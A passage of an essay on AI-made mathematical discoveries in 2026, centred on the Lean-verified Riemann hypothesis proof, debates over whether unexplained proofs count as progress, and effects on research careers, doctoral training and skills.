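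There is some indirect evidence that people were still making new discoveries. First Proof collected the problems for its October batch in August and September, and mathematicians again supplied questions they had solved but not yet published. The organisers plan another batch for January 2027.

### Why other sciences may not follow

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results in both training and research. The Leiden Declaration points out that developers can also generate new problems by computer, so the feedback for training is practically unlimited.

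Proving a theorem also needs no laboratory, so the share of the work that AI can shorten in the speed-up formula is close to 100% once someone has stated the problem. Mathematicians had also written down thousands of precise questions that nobody could answer. Bloom's website alone lists 652 open Erdős problems. Few biologists could give an AI company a list of questions whose answers a computer could check.

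Weinreich adds some commercial reasons. AI companies already employed mathematicians, the public regards mathematics as extremely difficult, and a company can give away a theorem without losing profit. A company that found a promising drug would have good reason to keep it secret. Part of the difference between mathematics and other sciences may therefore reflect what companies choose to work on and publish rather than what AI can do.

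Even within mathematics, the results of 2026 cover only part of the work, because AI solved problems that people had already posed. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good questions and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they know of no way yet to test whether AI can do the former.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that mathematicians might be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. The comparison seems most likely to hold for work that a computer can check, such as much of programming, and for the calculations that scientists do between experiments.

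## Whether results that nobody understands count as progress

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof without having to read it. They used a statement of the theorem that experts had already vetted, and left several independently written checkers to verify the proof. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Kevin Buzzard says, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

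If science only has to establish what is true, AI finished science's work on the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But some mathematicians and philosophers hold that science also has to give people understanding. If they are right, machine discovery cannot replace human research by itself, however many results it produces.

### Rav's oracle

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that immediately answers "true" or "false" to any precise mathematical question. No such machine can exist, because no program can decide every mathematical question, but Rav wanted to know what mathematicians would lose if they had one. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) sets out the argument. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with this machine could stop proving theorems and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would be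 a mistake, because proofs also provide methods, constructions and connections to other problems.

If a machine had declared Fermat's Last Theorem true in 1993 without a proof, mathematicians would have learned that a certain equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers, a fact with few uses. Andrew Wiles's proof also gave them a way to connect elliptic curves with objects called modular forms. Wiles proved the connection for one class of curves, and by 2001 others had built on his method to prove it for all elliptic curves whose equations use only whole numbers and fractions.

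Mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because they want more from a proof than certainty. A second proof may remove an unnecessary assumption or introduce a technique that works elsewhere.

The logician Enayat points out that current AI goes further than Rav's machine, because it supplies proofs as well as answers. This weakens Rav's argument as a defence of human mathematicians, because if proofs matter for the methods in them, a proof by Claude may contain methods as good as anyone's. Rav's argument still implies that somebody has to extract those methods and use them. Enayat expects people to learn from some machine-made proofs, but thinks certified proofs will probably accumulate much faster than methods people can reuse.

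Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their computer checked more cases than anyone could go through by hand. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can take it in well enough to recognise and reproduce it. Nobody could read the whole four-colour proof, although anyone could rerun the program. Still, people had devised the strategy and could explain it in a lecture, which nobody could do for the Riemann proof in November 2026.

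### Tao's five stages

Mathematicians could say more exactly what is missing from a result that nobody understands if they agreed on what they want from a proof. Tao tries to work this out by starting with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revising it each time it leads to something mathematicians would not want.

| Goal | What can still go wrong | Stage added |
|---|---|---|
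| Generate solutions | Many of them are wrong | Verification |
| Generate and verify them | Nobody understands some of the correct ones | Exposition |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians do not absorb or use them | Publication |
| Also get the community to accept them | They keep the form in which someone first proved them | Canonicalisation |

Mathematicians needed verification long before AI, since any of them with a public email address receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. They also need exposition, because the website that collects Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to vouch for many of these, and some of the people who submitted them admit that they are not qualified to do so.

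Tao considers a result published only once editors and referees have accepted it and other mathematicians have worked it into their own research, so putting a paper online is not enough. Authors can help by writing well and describing their false starts, but they cannot make others absorb the result.

Canonicalisation is the slow process by which mathematicians refine a result into its best form and it enters textbooks and the standard toolkit. They find the right level of generality, replace the first proof with a better one and connect the result to related ones. Tao considers this the most valuable stage and the one AI can speed up least, because it depends on broad agreement. AI companies have benefited from it, since their models were trained on mathematical texts that people had spent centuries improving.

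In the past, mathematicians could focus on solving problems and mostly achieve the field's other goals as well. To solve a hard problem, they usually had to invent a technique. Colleagues then formed a community around it, taught it to students and wrote textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of how well mathematics was doing.

Tao thinks this may stop working because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If an AI company can solve a problem without teaching anyone a technique, the number of solved problems can rise without any increase in what it used to indicate. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative models optimise for output that looks right, and companies gain from achievements that are easy to announce. Lean solves part of the problem, because a proof that only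 looks right will not compile. But a model can still neglect everything Lean does not check, including length, clarity and credit to earlier authors.

### Queues for proofs

Tao expects proofs in mathematics to go from scarce to abundant, with unfinished work piling up between the stages that take a proof from generation to textbooks. Suppose AI generates 1,000 proofs a year. Computers verify 800 of them, authors write readable papers on 300, referees accept 100, and textbook writers include 10. After one year, 200 proofs are waiting for verification, 500 for a readable paper, 200 for referees and 90 for inclusion in textbooks.

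Now suppose better AI makes verification and writing instant. All 1,000 proofs reach the referees, who still accept only 100, so 900 wait there and the textbooks gain no more than before. Refereeing and canonicalisation are bottlenecks in the same way as growing cells or ageing mice, but mathematicians can leave most of their queue alone. A correct proof of an unimportant theorem does no harm if nobody reads it, provided people can find the important proofs.

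Tao wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. On this view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. The STOC conference applies a similar test through its compulsory videos.

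The Riemann proof would have failed Tao's test on the day of its release, because Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used. But if he had waited to release it until he could give the talk, nobody else could have checked, shortened or studied the proof in the meantime. The test makes more sense for journals, which certify finished work, than for deciding whether to release a verified file.

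### Digesting the Riemann proof

The proof arrived in more than 175,000 files. Only one contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

Volunteers first tried to trim the code automatically by deleting everything the theorem did not use. This removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had previously put into Lean.

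On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a shorter proof that he, some colleagues and Claude had produced by rewriting the original. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. The original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. By the next day, Rubinstein (2026) had reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers had accepted the shorter proof and that it proved the same theorems.

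Mathematics has rarely moved this fast. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, but his proof had a gap and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof 25 years later. But shortening a proof and explaining it are different tasks. Sernau's team also released an edition for readers, with documentation and a guide, that is about four times as long as the compact one.

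So far, people have understood the outline. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for an input s adds up 1/nˢ over every positive whole number n. With s = 2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime gives the same total, which is why the function contains information about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line.

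Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Show that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit throughout long stretches of numbers, for example from a million to a billion, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums above that limit, so no such zero exists.
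3. Use a known symmetry, which pairs each zero on the right with one on the left, to rule out zeros on the left as well.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of constructions called theta lifts. For numbers around a million, the chain has about a thousand links. Specialists can follow the other two steps with fairly standard methods.

The written accounts do not fully prove this hard step. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and its first version appeared the day after the announcement. It derives the hypothesis from the bound on the sums, but reduces that bound to thirteen further statements and does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also does not derive the bound. Lean has checked the bound, so it is not in doubt. But these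 accounts explain mainly how the bound leads to the theorem, and much less why it holds.

Other people used the proof before anyone had finished explaining it. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom Math had extended the proof's method to a more general form of the hypothesis, for whole families of number systems. The extension depends on three published theorems that Axiom took as given. Rav valued proofs for supplying methods that work on other problems, as this one did. So the need to reuse methods does not by itself guarantee that people will have to understand them.

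### Whether an unread proof is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede take a stronger view than Tao. They argue that a proof in the full sense is something people can understand, share and gain insight from.

De Toffoli and Duede start from what sets proof apart from other evidence. Most people believe that the Earth is 150 million kilometres from the Sun because astronomers have told them so. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can go through the proof instead of relying on anyone's word, but only if the proof is intelligible. Mathematicians have long regarded formal proofs as the ideal, but for most of history they also had to grasp the main ideas to prove anything new. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal, because they can now have a formal proof without grasping its main ideas.

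The opposing view can draw on a definition of proof from about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026) attributes to David Hilbert in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of formal statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as "B" follows from "A" and "A implies B". The definition does not require anyone to read or understand the list, so by this standard the 17 million lines were a proof as soon as they compiled.

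Mathematicians already rely on other people's word all the time, which weakens De Toffoli and Duede's point about doing so. Very few had read the 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups, and those who relied on it were also trusting John Walter's faulty argument. Someone who relies on Lean has to trust software, but can rerun the check themselves with a separately written checker. Rubinstein published the scripts for doing this.

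An argument written for human readers can still fail to be a proof. Alessandro Masullo released a rival 940-page argument for the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, on the same day as Alpöge. By McBurnett's account, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it was supposed to prove.

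Truth and usefulness do not depend on readers either. Romero (2026) observes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we now know the hypothesis is true even if we do not know why. Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version, which guarantees the results of a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in the 1970s. For a 100-digit number, a computer runs a simple calculation about 106,000 times at most. If the number passes every time, it is certainly prime, and a programmer can rely on that result without understanding the proof.

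The proof's practical benefit is small, since a primality test that needs no unproved hypothesis has existed since 2002. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* also calls fears for bank encryption overstated. Mathematicians mainly hoped a proof would help them understand primes, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that a Lean file alone does not do this. But "empty" is too strong a word for a proof that settled hundreds of other results. It seems better to count it as progress in what mathematicians know and can use, and to treat understanding as a further gain that had only begun by December.

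### Prediction without theory

An unexplained result is riskier in empirical science than in mathematics, where a proved theorem has no exceptions. A model that has predicted well so far may fail on the next case, and without a theory scientists have little idea when to expect this.

Researchers have worked with unexplained predictions before. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off:

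wavelength = 364.5 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres

Balmer's formula gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, which match the four lines he knew. For n = 7 it gives 397, and astronomers had already measured a line there. Balmer did not know why the formula worked. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a model in which an electron can occupy only certain orbits. The model also accounted for lines from helium atoms missing one electron, which Balmer's formula did not cover.

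Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Insisting on an explanation first would have denied patients a good drug. Trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, although an explanation helps researchers foresee side effects and design new drugs.

AlphaFold has the strengths and limits of Balmer's formula on a much larger scale. In *The Death Of The Scientist* (2025), the physicist and astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker writes that many people consider the protein folding problem unsolved. AlphaFold learned from more than 150,000 protein structures determined by experiment. It does not explain the physics of folding or how a protein reaches its final shape. It works well for proteins made from the roughly 20 amino acids common in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, but the data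 AlphaFold would need to predict the shapes of proteins made from those do not exist. A good physical theory of folding might cover them, just as Bohr's model covered ionized helium.

Walker also questions whether AI would be doing science even if it could follow every step of the scientific method. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that no universal method exists, and Walker adds that scientists have usually worked out their methods after making discoveries. If so, automating today's procedures would not automate the invention of new ones. But this does not show that AI cannot invent them. AlphaFold is a narrow tool from an earlier generation, and AI that can design its own experiments might collect the missing data or look for the theory.

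Scientists may also think they understand something when they do not. In a 2024 *Nature* article, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of three such illusions among scientists who use AI. These scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI can test. They may also take the AI's output as objective, although its data and design reflect particular people's choices.

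Psychologists have good evidence for the illusion of depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. The illusion of breadth fits the finding of Hao and colleagues that AI papers cluster on topics with plenty of data. Messeri and Crockett warn of a plausible danger, but they did not measure how often working scientists fall for any of the three illusions.

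### AI as the explainer

So far, AI has mostly found results and people have explained them. If AI becomes equally good at explaining results, it will do that too.

There are signs that AI is getting better at explaining mathematics. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most or all of the papers in OpenAI's October release were hard to read, even for experts. Lance Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite one of them, about the limits of approximate solutions to computing problems, and got a better-written version. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive introduction to the zeta function. That is easier than explaining a new proof, because people had already explained the zeta function many times.

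Tao finds the record mixed, and his complaints match those of First Proof's referees, who saw AI rush through the hardest steps. He expects this to improve, but thinks prose can also become too smooth. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a student, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

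Polished explanations could therefore make the illusion of depth worse, because readers may mistake an easy read for understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests that one remedy is to make people explain the thing themselves. Tao's talk does this for mathematicians, especially if the audience can ask questions. A speaker who has only memorised a good summary will struggle when someone asks what happens without one of the assumptions.

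In a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, Ted Chiang imagined that enhanced humans had taken over research. These "metahumans" are far more intelligent than anyone else and no longer publish in a form that ordinary people can follow, so all that is left for ordinary scientists is to interpret their work. Some readers find this bleak, but the narrator defends interpretation as worth doing. Enayat makes a gloomier comparison to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which generations of scholars build a discipline around a sentient ocean and largely fail to understand it.

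Chiang's metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves, whereas anyone can ask an AI model for a simpler account and keep asking. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian of science Slava Gerovitch expect AI agents to distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people, and mathematicians to interpret it. They compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone and gold becomes too plentiful to use as money. They therefore want recognition to go to exposition, teaching and synthesis instead. McBurnett, who summarises their essay, notes that Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.

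A weakness of this proposal is that the same AI agents could make good exposition as plentiful as theorems. Departments that reward well-written surveys would then have the same problem with surveys that they now have with papers.

Some tasks remain even if AI writes every explanation. Someone, possibly with AI's help, has to confirm that a formal theorem means what people take it to mean. For this reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor think that learning to read Lean will become more useful even as AI takes over writing it (*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*). People also have to decide which results belong in textbooks, at least as long as people are the ones who read them.

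A person cannot delegate learning. Claude can clearly explain why the bound on the prime sums holds, but Buzzard will know why the theorem is true only after working through the explanation. If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, AI can shorten the work of learning but cannot do it for them. If the purpose is to have true theorems that others can use, nobody has to do that work, and funders may stop paying for it.

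## How human research could stop while discovery continues

People could stop doing research without any disaster or ban if funders want true theorems and do not mind whether anyone understands them. Scientists might put projects off until better AI arrives, or give up because AI gets the credit they used to get. Universities might stop paying for the jobs in which beginners learn to do research. Scientists who hand their work to AI might lose the skills to do it themselves. AI could keep making discoveries in all of these cases.

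As of December 2026, few scientists seemed to be waiting. American universities were cutting doctoral places, but mainly for lack of money.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose a project would take T years with today's AI, and AI speeds up this kind of work at a constant exponential rate g. Someone who waits t years before starting then needs only T·exp(−gt) years for the work, so the number of years until the project ends is

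t + T·exp(−gt)

Waiting one more day delays the start by a day but also shortens the work. It pays as long as it shortens the work by more than a day, which is true until gT·exp(−gt) falls to 1. Solving for t gives the best wait:

t = ln(gT)/g

If gT is 1 or less, it is best to start at once. Otherwise it is best to wait until the work would take 1/g years, however long it would have taken at first.

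If AI doubles the speed of research every year, g is 0.693. The best time to start a six-year project is then about 2.1 years from now. By then the work goes a little over four times as fast and takes 1.4 years, so the project ends 3.5 years from now instead of six. Any project that would take less than about 1.4 years at today's speed should start now.

The name "wait calculation" comes from *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006), a paper about when to leave for another star. A ship that leaves today may arrive after a faster one built later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer for a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, and the trip will take them 145 years. With today's rockets it would take about 12,000 years. These numbers fit the formula above if ship speed grows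 at half the overall rate, or about 0.7% a year. Kennedy worried that a civilisation might keep putting off the journey because each crew expected a later one to overtake it.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers in Arizona, had derived the same formula for computing in 1999. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months if started now is not worth delaying. For one that would take 41 months, the best delay is about a year, which makes it finish about three months sooner.

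Ethan Mollick, who builds teaching games at the Wharton School, applied the idea to AI in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He had helped design a board game that led teams through the innovation process, and a team could often produce a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. When GPT-4 came out, he set it up to produce a few dozen in a couple of minutes, and he concluded that the designers could have waited.

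AI safety researchers have made the same argument on online forums about projects that are mostly engineering. They suggest writing a plan for such a project and waiting to build it until an AI agent can do so. If coding time halves every year, a project that needs a year of coding now will need three months of coding two years from now.

### What the wait calculation leaves out

A reader of Mollick's article pointed out that scientists, unlike Kennedy's travellers, can change ships on the way. When a better model comes out, a team that has already started can switch to it, and by then it knows the problem and has its data ready.

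This reverses the answer. In t years, a team that upgrades continuously does work that would take (exp(gt) − 1)/g years at today's speed, so it finishes a project that would take T years at today's speed in ln(1 + gT)/g years. The table compares the two when speed doubles every year.

| Length of the project with today's AI | Best wait | End if the team waits and then uses one model throughout | End if the team starts now and upgrades |
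|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 years | 1.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 years | 2.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 years | 3.1 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |

Waiting can still save labour. If a team waits 2.1 years before starting the six-year project and then upgrades as it goes, it finishes after 3.1 years but works for only one year. A scientist with several projects might therefore sensibly leave the one with the most programming until last, but the saving is not a reason to stop doing research.

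The formula also assumes that AI speeds up the whole project. Suppose a six-year study of ageing in mice consists of one year of desk work and five years of work with the mice that AI can't shorten. Only the desk work counts as T, and since it takes less than 1.4 years, the laboratory should start now.

Progress in AI might also stall. If it stopped on the day a team decided to wait, the six-year project would end after 8.1 years. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same formula to decide when not to run a computer simulation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail. Kennedy, quoted in Centauri Dreams, advised travellers to rely on the known growth rate and not to delay in the hope of a breakthrough. Nobody has a reliable value of g for research, and after a year like 2026 in mathematics, a steady rate may not describe progress well.

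Early work also teaches researchers things besides the result. They may learn from a first attempt that the question makes no sense, before an agent spends money on it. Mollick admits that years of building games by hand made it possible to get AI to build one. Some results also lose value if they come late, such as a vaccine during an epidemic or the discovery of a security flaw that attackers may also find. Others become impossible to obtain once a glacier has melted or a language has lost its last speaker.

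Researchers who wait for AI to solve their problems can also harm other people. One number theorist taking two years off has little effect on the field, but if all number theorists did, no students would learn the subject in the meantime, and fewer people would be able to judge the proofs that AI eventually produced.

There is little sign of this in mathematics so far. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, counted the people who posted mathematics papers on arXiv, excluding papers also listed under computer science. Their number rose from 8,267 in September 2025 to 13,536 a year later, while the number of papers more than doubled, from 3,945 to 8,203. These people were clearly not waiting, though the counts don't measure how much of the work they did themselves.

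### Losing the credit

Scientists mostly earn credit by being first. Suppose AI has a 50% chance each year of solving an open problem. A scientist who needs two years to solve it has a 25% chance of doing so first, and one who needs five years has about a 3% chance. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, and at these odds someone with a project that long would have less than a 1% chance of finishing first.

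A scientist who thinks this way can still do research. Short projects are still fairly safe, and so are obscure questions and questions that depend on data no one else has. But the famous hard problems that draw people into a subject become too risky. A company can also make everyone else less likely to succeed by spending more on computing, as mathematicians learned in September.

Even mathematicians who finish first may get less credit, because colleagues cannot tell how much of the work was theirs. Departments could reward explanation and teaching instead, as several mathematicians have proposed. That would keep people in mathematics, though some would no longer do research.

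### Fourie's model of the research team

Most scientists learn research as junior members of a team, running experiments, writing code and working out proofs for a senior scientist who sets the direction. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models what happens to junior scientists as AI takes over more of these tasks.

AI has two opposite effects on junior jobs. It makes research cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but it also leaves juniors a smaller share of the tasks. The number of junior jobs is the laboratory's total work multiplied by the share that AI does not do.

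In Fourie's benchmark case, AI does a task at a tenth of the cost of a junior researcher, and a laboratory that doubles its work raises its output by about 50%. The figures below follow from the model's equations, with the laboratory's size before AI set to 1.

| Share of tasks AI does | Laboratory's total work | Junior jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
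| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Junior jobs peak when AI does about 93% of the tasks, then fall steeply until only one senior researcher is left, directing machines. In fields where people must always do more than about 7% of the tasks, for instance because someone has to handle animals, junior jobs don't decline and teams only grow.

The Transmitter's essay on mass-produced science describes a similar pattern in the textile industry. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, decades before weaving. Spinners lost their livelihoods, while cheap yarn gave hand-loom weavers a boom that lasted until power looms ended it in the early 1800s. The essay suggests that pure mathematicians may be the spinners of this century and biologists the weavers, and that the biologists' boom could last 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

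The boom in Fourie's model requires laboratories to spend much more. In the table, the laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks spends about 12 times as much as it did before AI. A drug company might spend that much if research became so much more profitable. But most university laboratories depend on grants, which do not grow just because AI has become cheaper, so a fixed budget seems more realistic for them. With a fixed budget and the same costs, junior jobs fall from the start, to 91% of their original number when AI does half the tasks and 53% when it does 90%.

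Fourie also estimates when team size will peak, using a simulation that combines the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete with assumptions about costs and the length of research tasks. In a field where AI could eventually do everything, teams stop growing in 2027 if everyone adopts AI at once, or in 2028 if adoption takes a while. If scientists hand over at most 80% to 100% of the tasks AI could do, team size peaks in only about half of the simulations. Fourie will use data up to the end of 2029 to test the forecast in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science.

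There is little evidence so far for or against the model. Fourie followed 2,279 senior researchers and their 36,186 preprints, comparing researchers who do mostly physical work with those who do mostly desk work. Up to December 2025, AI had no detectable effect on how many co-authors these researchers had. This is unsurprising because a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists found that use of coding agents took off only in late December 2025. A provisional extension of Fourie's study to June 2026 also found no detectable effect.

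The change may be faster, judging by Contaldi's figures. Between January and September 2026, people posted 70% more single-author papers in mathematics than in the same months of 2025, and 71% more in condensed matter physics. Papers with several authors rose by only 33% in mathematics and 13% in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% while the total number of papers fell. In experimental particle physics, where papers report measurements by large collaborations, the share of single-author papers did not rise.

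Senior researchers may be giving AI the work that they used to give to students. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, which Contaldi estimates would otherwise have taken at least a working week. But many of the new single authors may be people who had never posted a paper. Fourie's sample of established researchers would not include them, which could explain why the two studies differ. Neither study can determine which explanation is right, because arXiv does not record whether an author is a professor or a student.

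### Doctoral places

The number of people starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in the United States fell by 9.9% in 2025, according to the official count in NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). The total number of doctoral students still rose slightly, because most had started in earlier years. 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, gives the number of new students as 46,264. The number of new students fell by 16.2% among temporary visa holders and by 4.4% among citizens and permanent residents.

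The decline continued in 2026. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for that autumn. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, but applications from Americans rose by 3%, so the universities were turning away people who wanted to come.

AI probably had little to do with this. Miller and Smith, who work for the universities' association, blame cancelled grants and uncertainty about federal funding. They have an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports them. AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) found that first-year graduate enrolment in physics fell by 7% to 9%. More than half of the programmes that had planned to take fewer students gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.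 Katy Smith's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* reports that the University of Arizona used its own money to hold doctoral admissions steady in 2026. The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause, because universities chose their autumn 2025 students before capable research agents existed.

AI is harder to rule out as a reason for Dartmouth College's decision, announced in November 2026, to admit no new doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28. The programme normally admits seven to nine a year. 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026) reports that the college will not read the applications it has already received. Dartmouth's official reason is a review of the department, and it has promised to support current students until they finish.

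An unnamed mathematics professor at Dartmouth gave several other reasons, putting reduced federal support for theoretical research and the college's changed priorities first. The professor also said that AI undermines the traditional model of training, in which a student learns to prove things alone. The professor estimated that a doctorate costs Dartmouth at least $500,000 over five years, and administrators now ask why they should keep paying for it. *It Is a Small Math Program* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that the college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending.

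George Washington University had already paused five doctoral programmes for a year, including mathematics, because it was short of money. It plans to offer funded places in mathematics again for autumn 2027. Whether Dartmouth also offers funded places again will be more informative than its pause. A university short of money has to cut something, and AI may affect which programmes it cuts and which it later restores.

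Outside universities, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older workers, according to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Contaldi cites. Few of these young people are scientists, so the figure is only a warning of what could happen in research.

Employers have a reason to cut training posts even if they know they will need experts later. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a company whose AI does a task better than its less skilled workers. Letting these workers do the task anyway lowers output now but builds their skill. If they can then leave for a competitor, the company risks losing the benefit of that training. Laboratories are in the same position, since most doctoral students leave when they finish. This mattered less in the past because students did useful work while they learned.

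### Skills that fade

Beginners who do get a place may learn less if AI does the difficult parts. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) used an AI detector on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who completed American doctorates in science and engineering between 2019 and May 2026. The researchers also checked a sample of full texts to confirm that the abstracts were a fair guide. The detector found AI writing in 29% of the dissertations from 2026 and in none from before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

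They then used LinkedIn profiles to find out where the graduates went to work. Among people who finished the same programme at the same time, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues suspect that these students missed some of their training, because people often discover mistakes in their reasoning when they try to write it down. But a student who already has a job offer from a company has less reason to work hard on a dissertation. The study did not test anyone's skills, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

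Experiments have tested how AI use affects skills, though mostly on small tasks over short periods. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant were worse afterwards at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, especially if they had used it passively. They also did not save a significant amount of time. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a similar result for high-school students, in which those with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions but worse in an exam they took without it.

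*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked on logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help in one of them. People asked for more help when asking had little downside, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. This may be because weaker reasoners asked more often, but the analysis found that the number of requests mattered less than how much people had still worked out for themselves. That suggests making people try first and then giving them hints. In *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, Mol (2026) similarly recommends that when scientists need to understand an answer, they tell the AI to withhold it and ask them questions until they reach it.

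It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. In the best-known study, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It adds that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. The study is a reason to test scientists in the same way, which nobody seems to have done.

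Human research would end slowly if scientists gradually lost their skills. Three postdoctoral fellows interviewed in Fullerton's *Why AI is not replacing scientists* (2026) expect AI to take over repetitive tasks and leave scientists more time for hypotheses and interpretation. That may well be true of people who learned to interpret data by spending years on repetitive tasks. But the fellows also worry that students who overuse AI will miss what people learn from making mistakes. If they are right, the loss will become obvious only when the current generation of scientists retires.

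### Chess and Go

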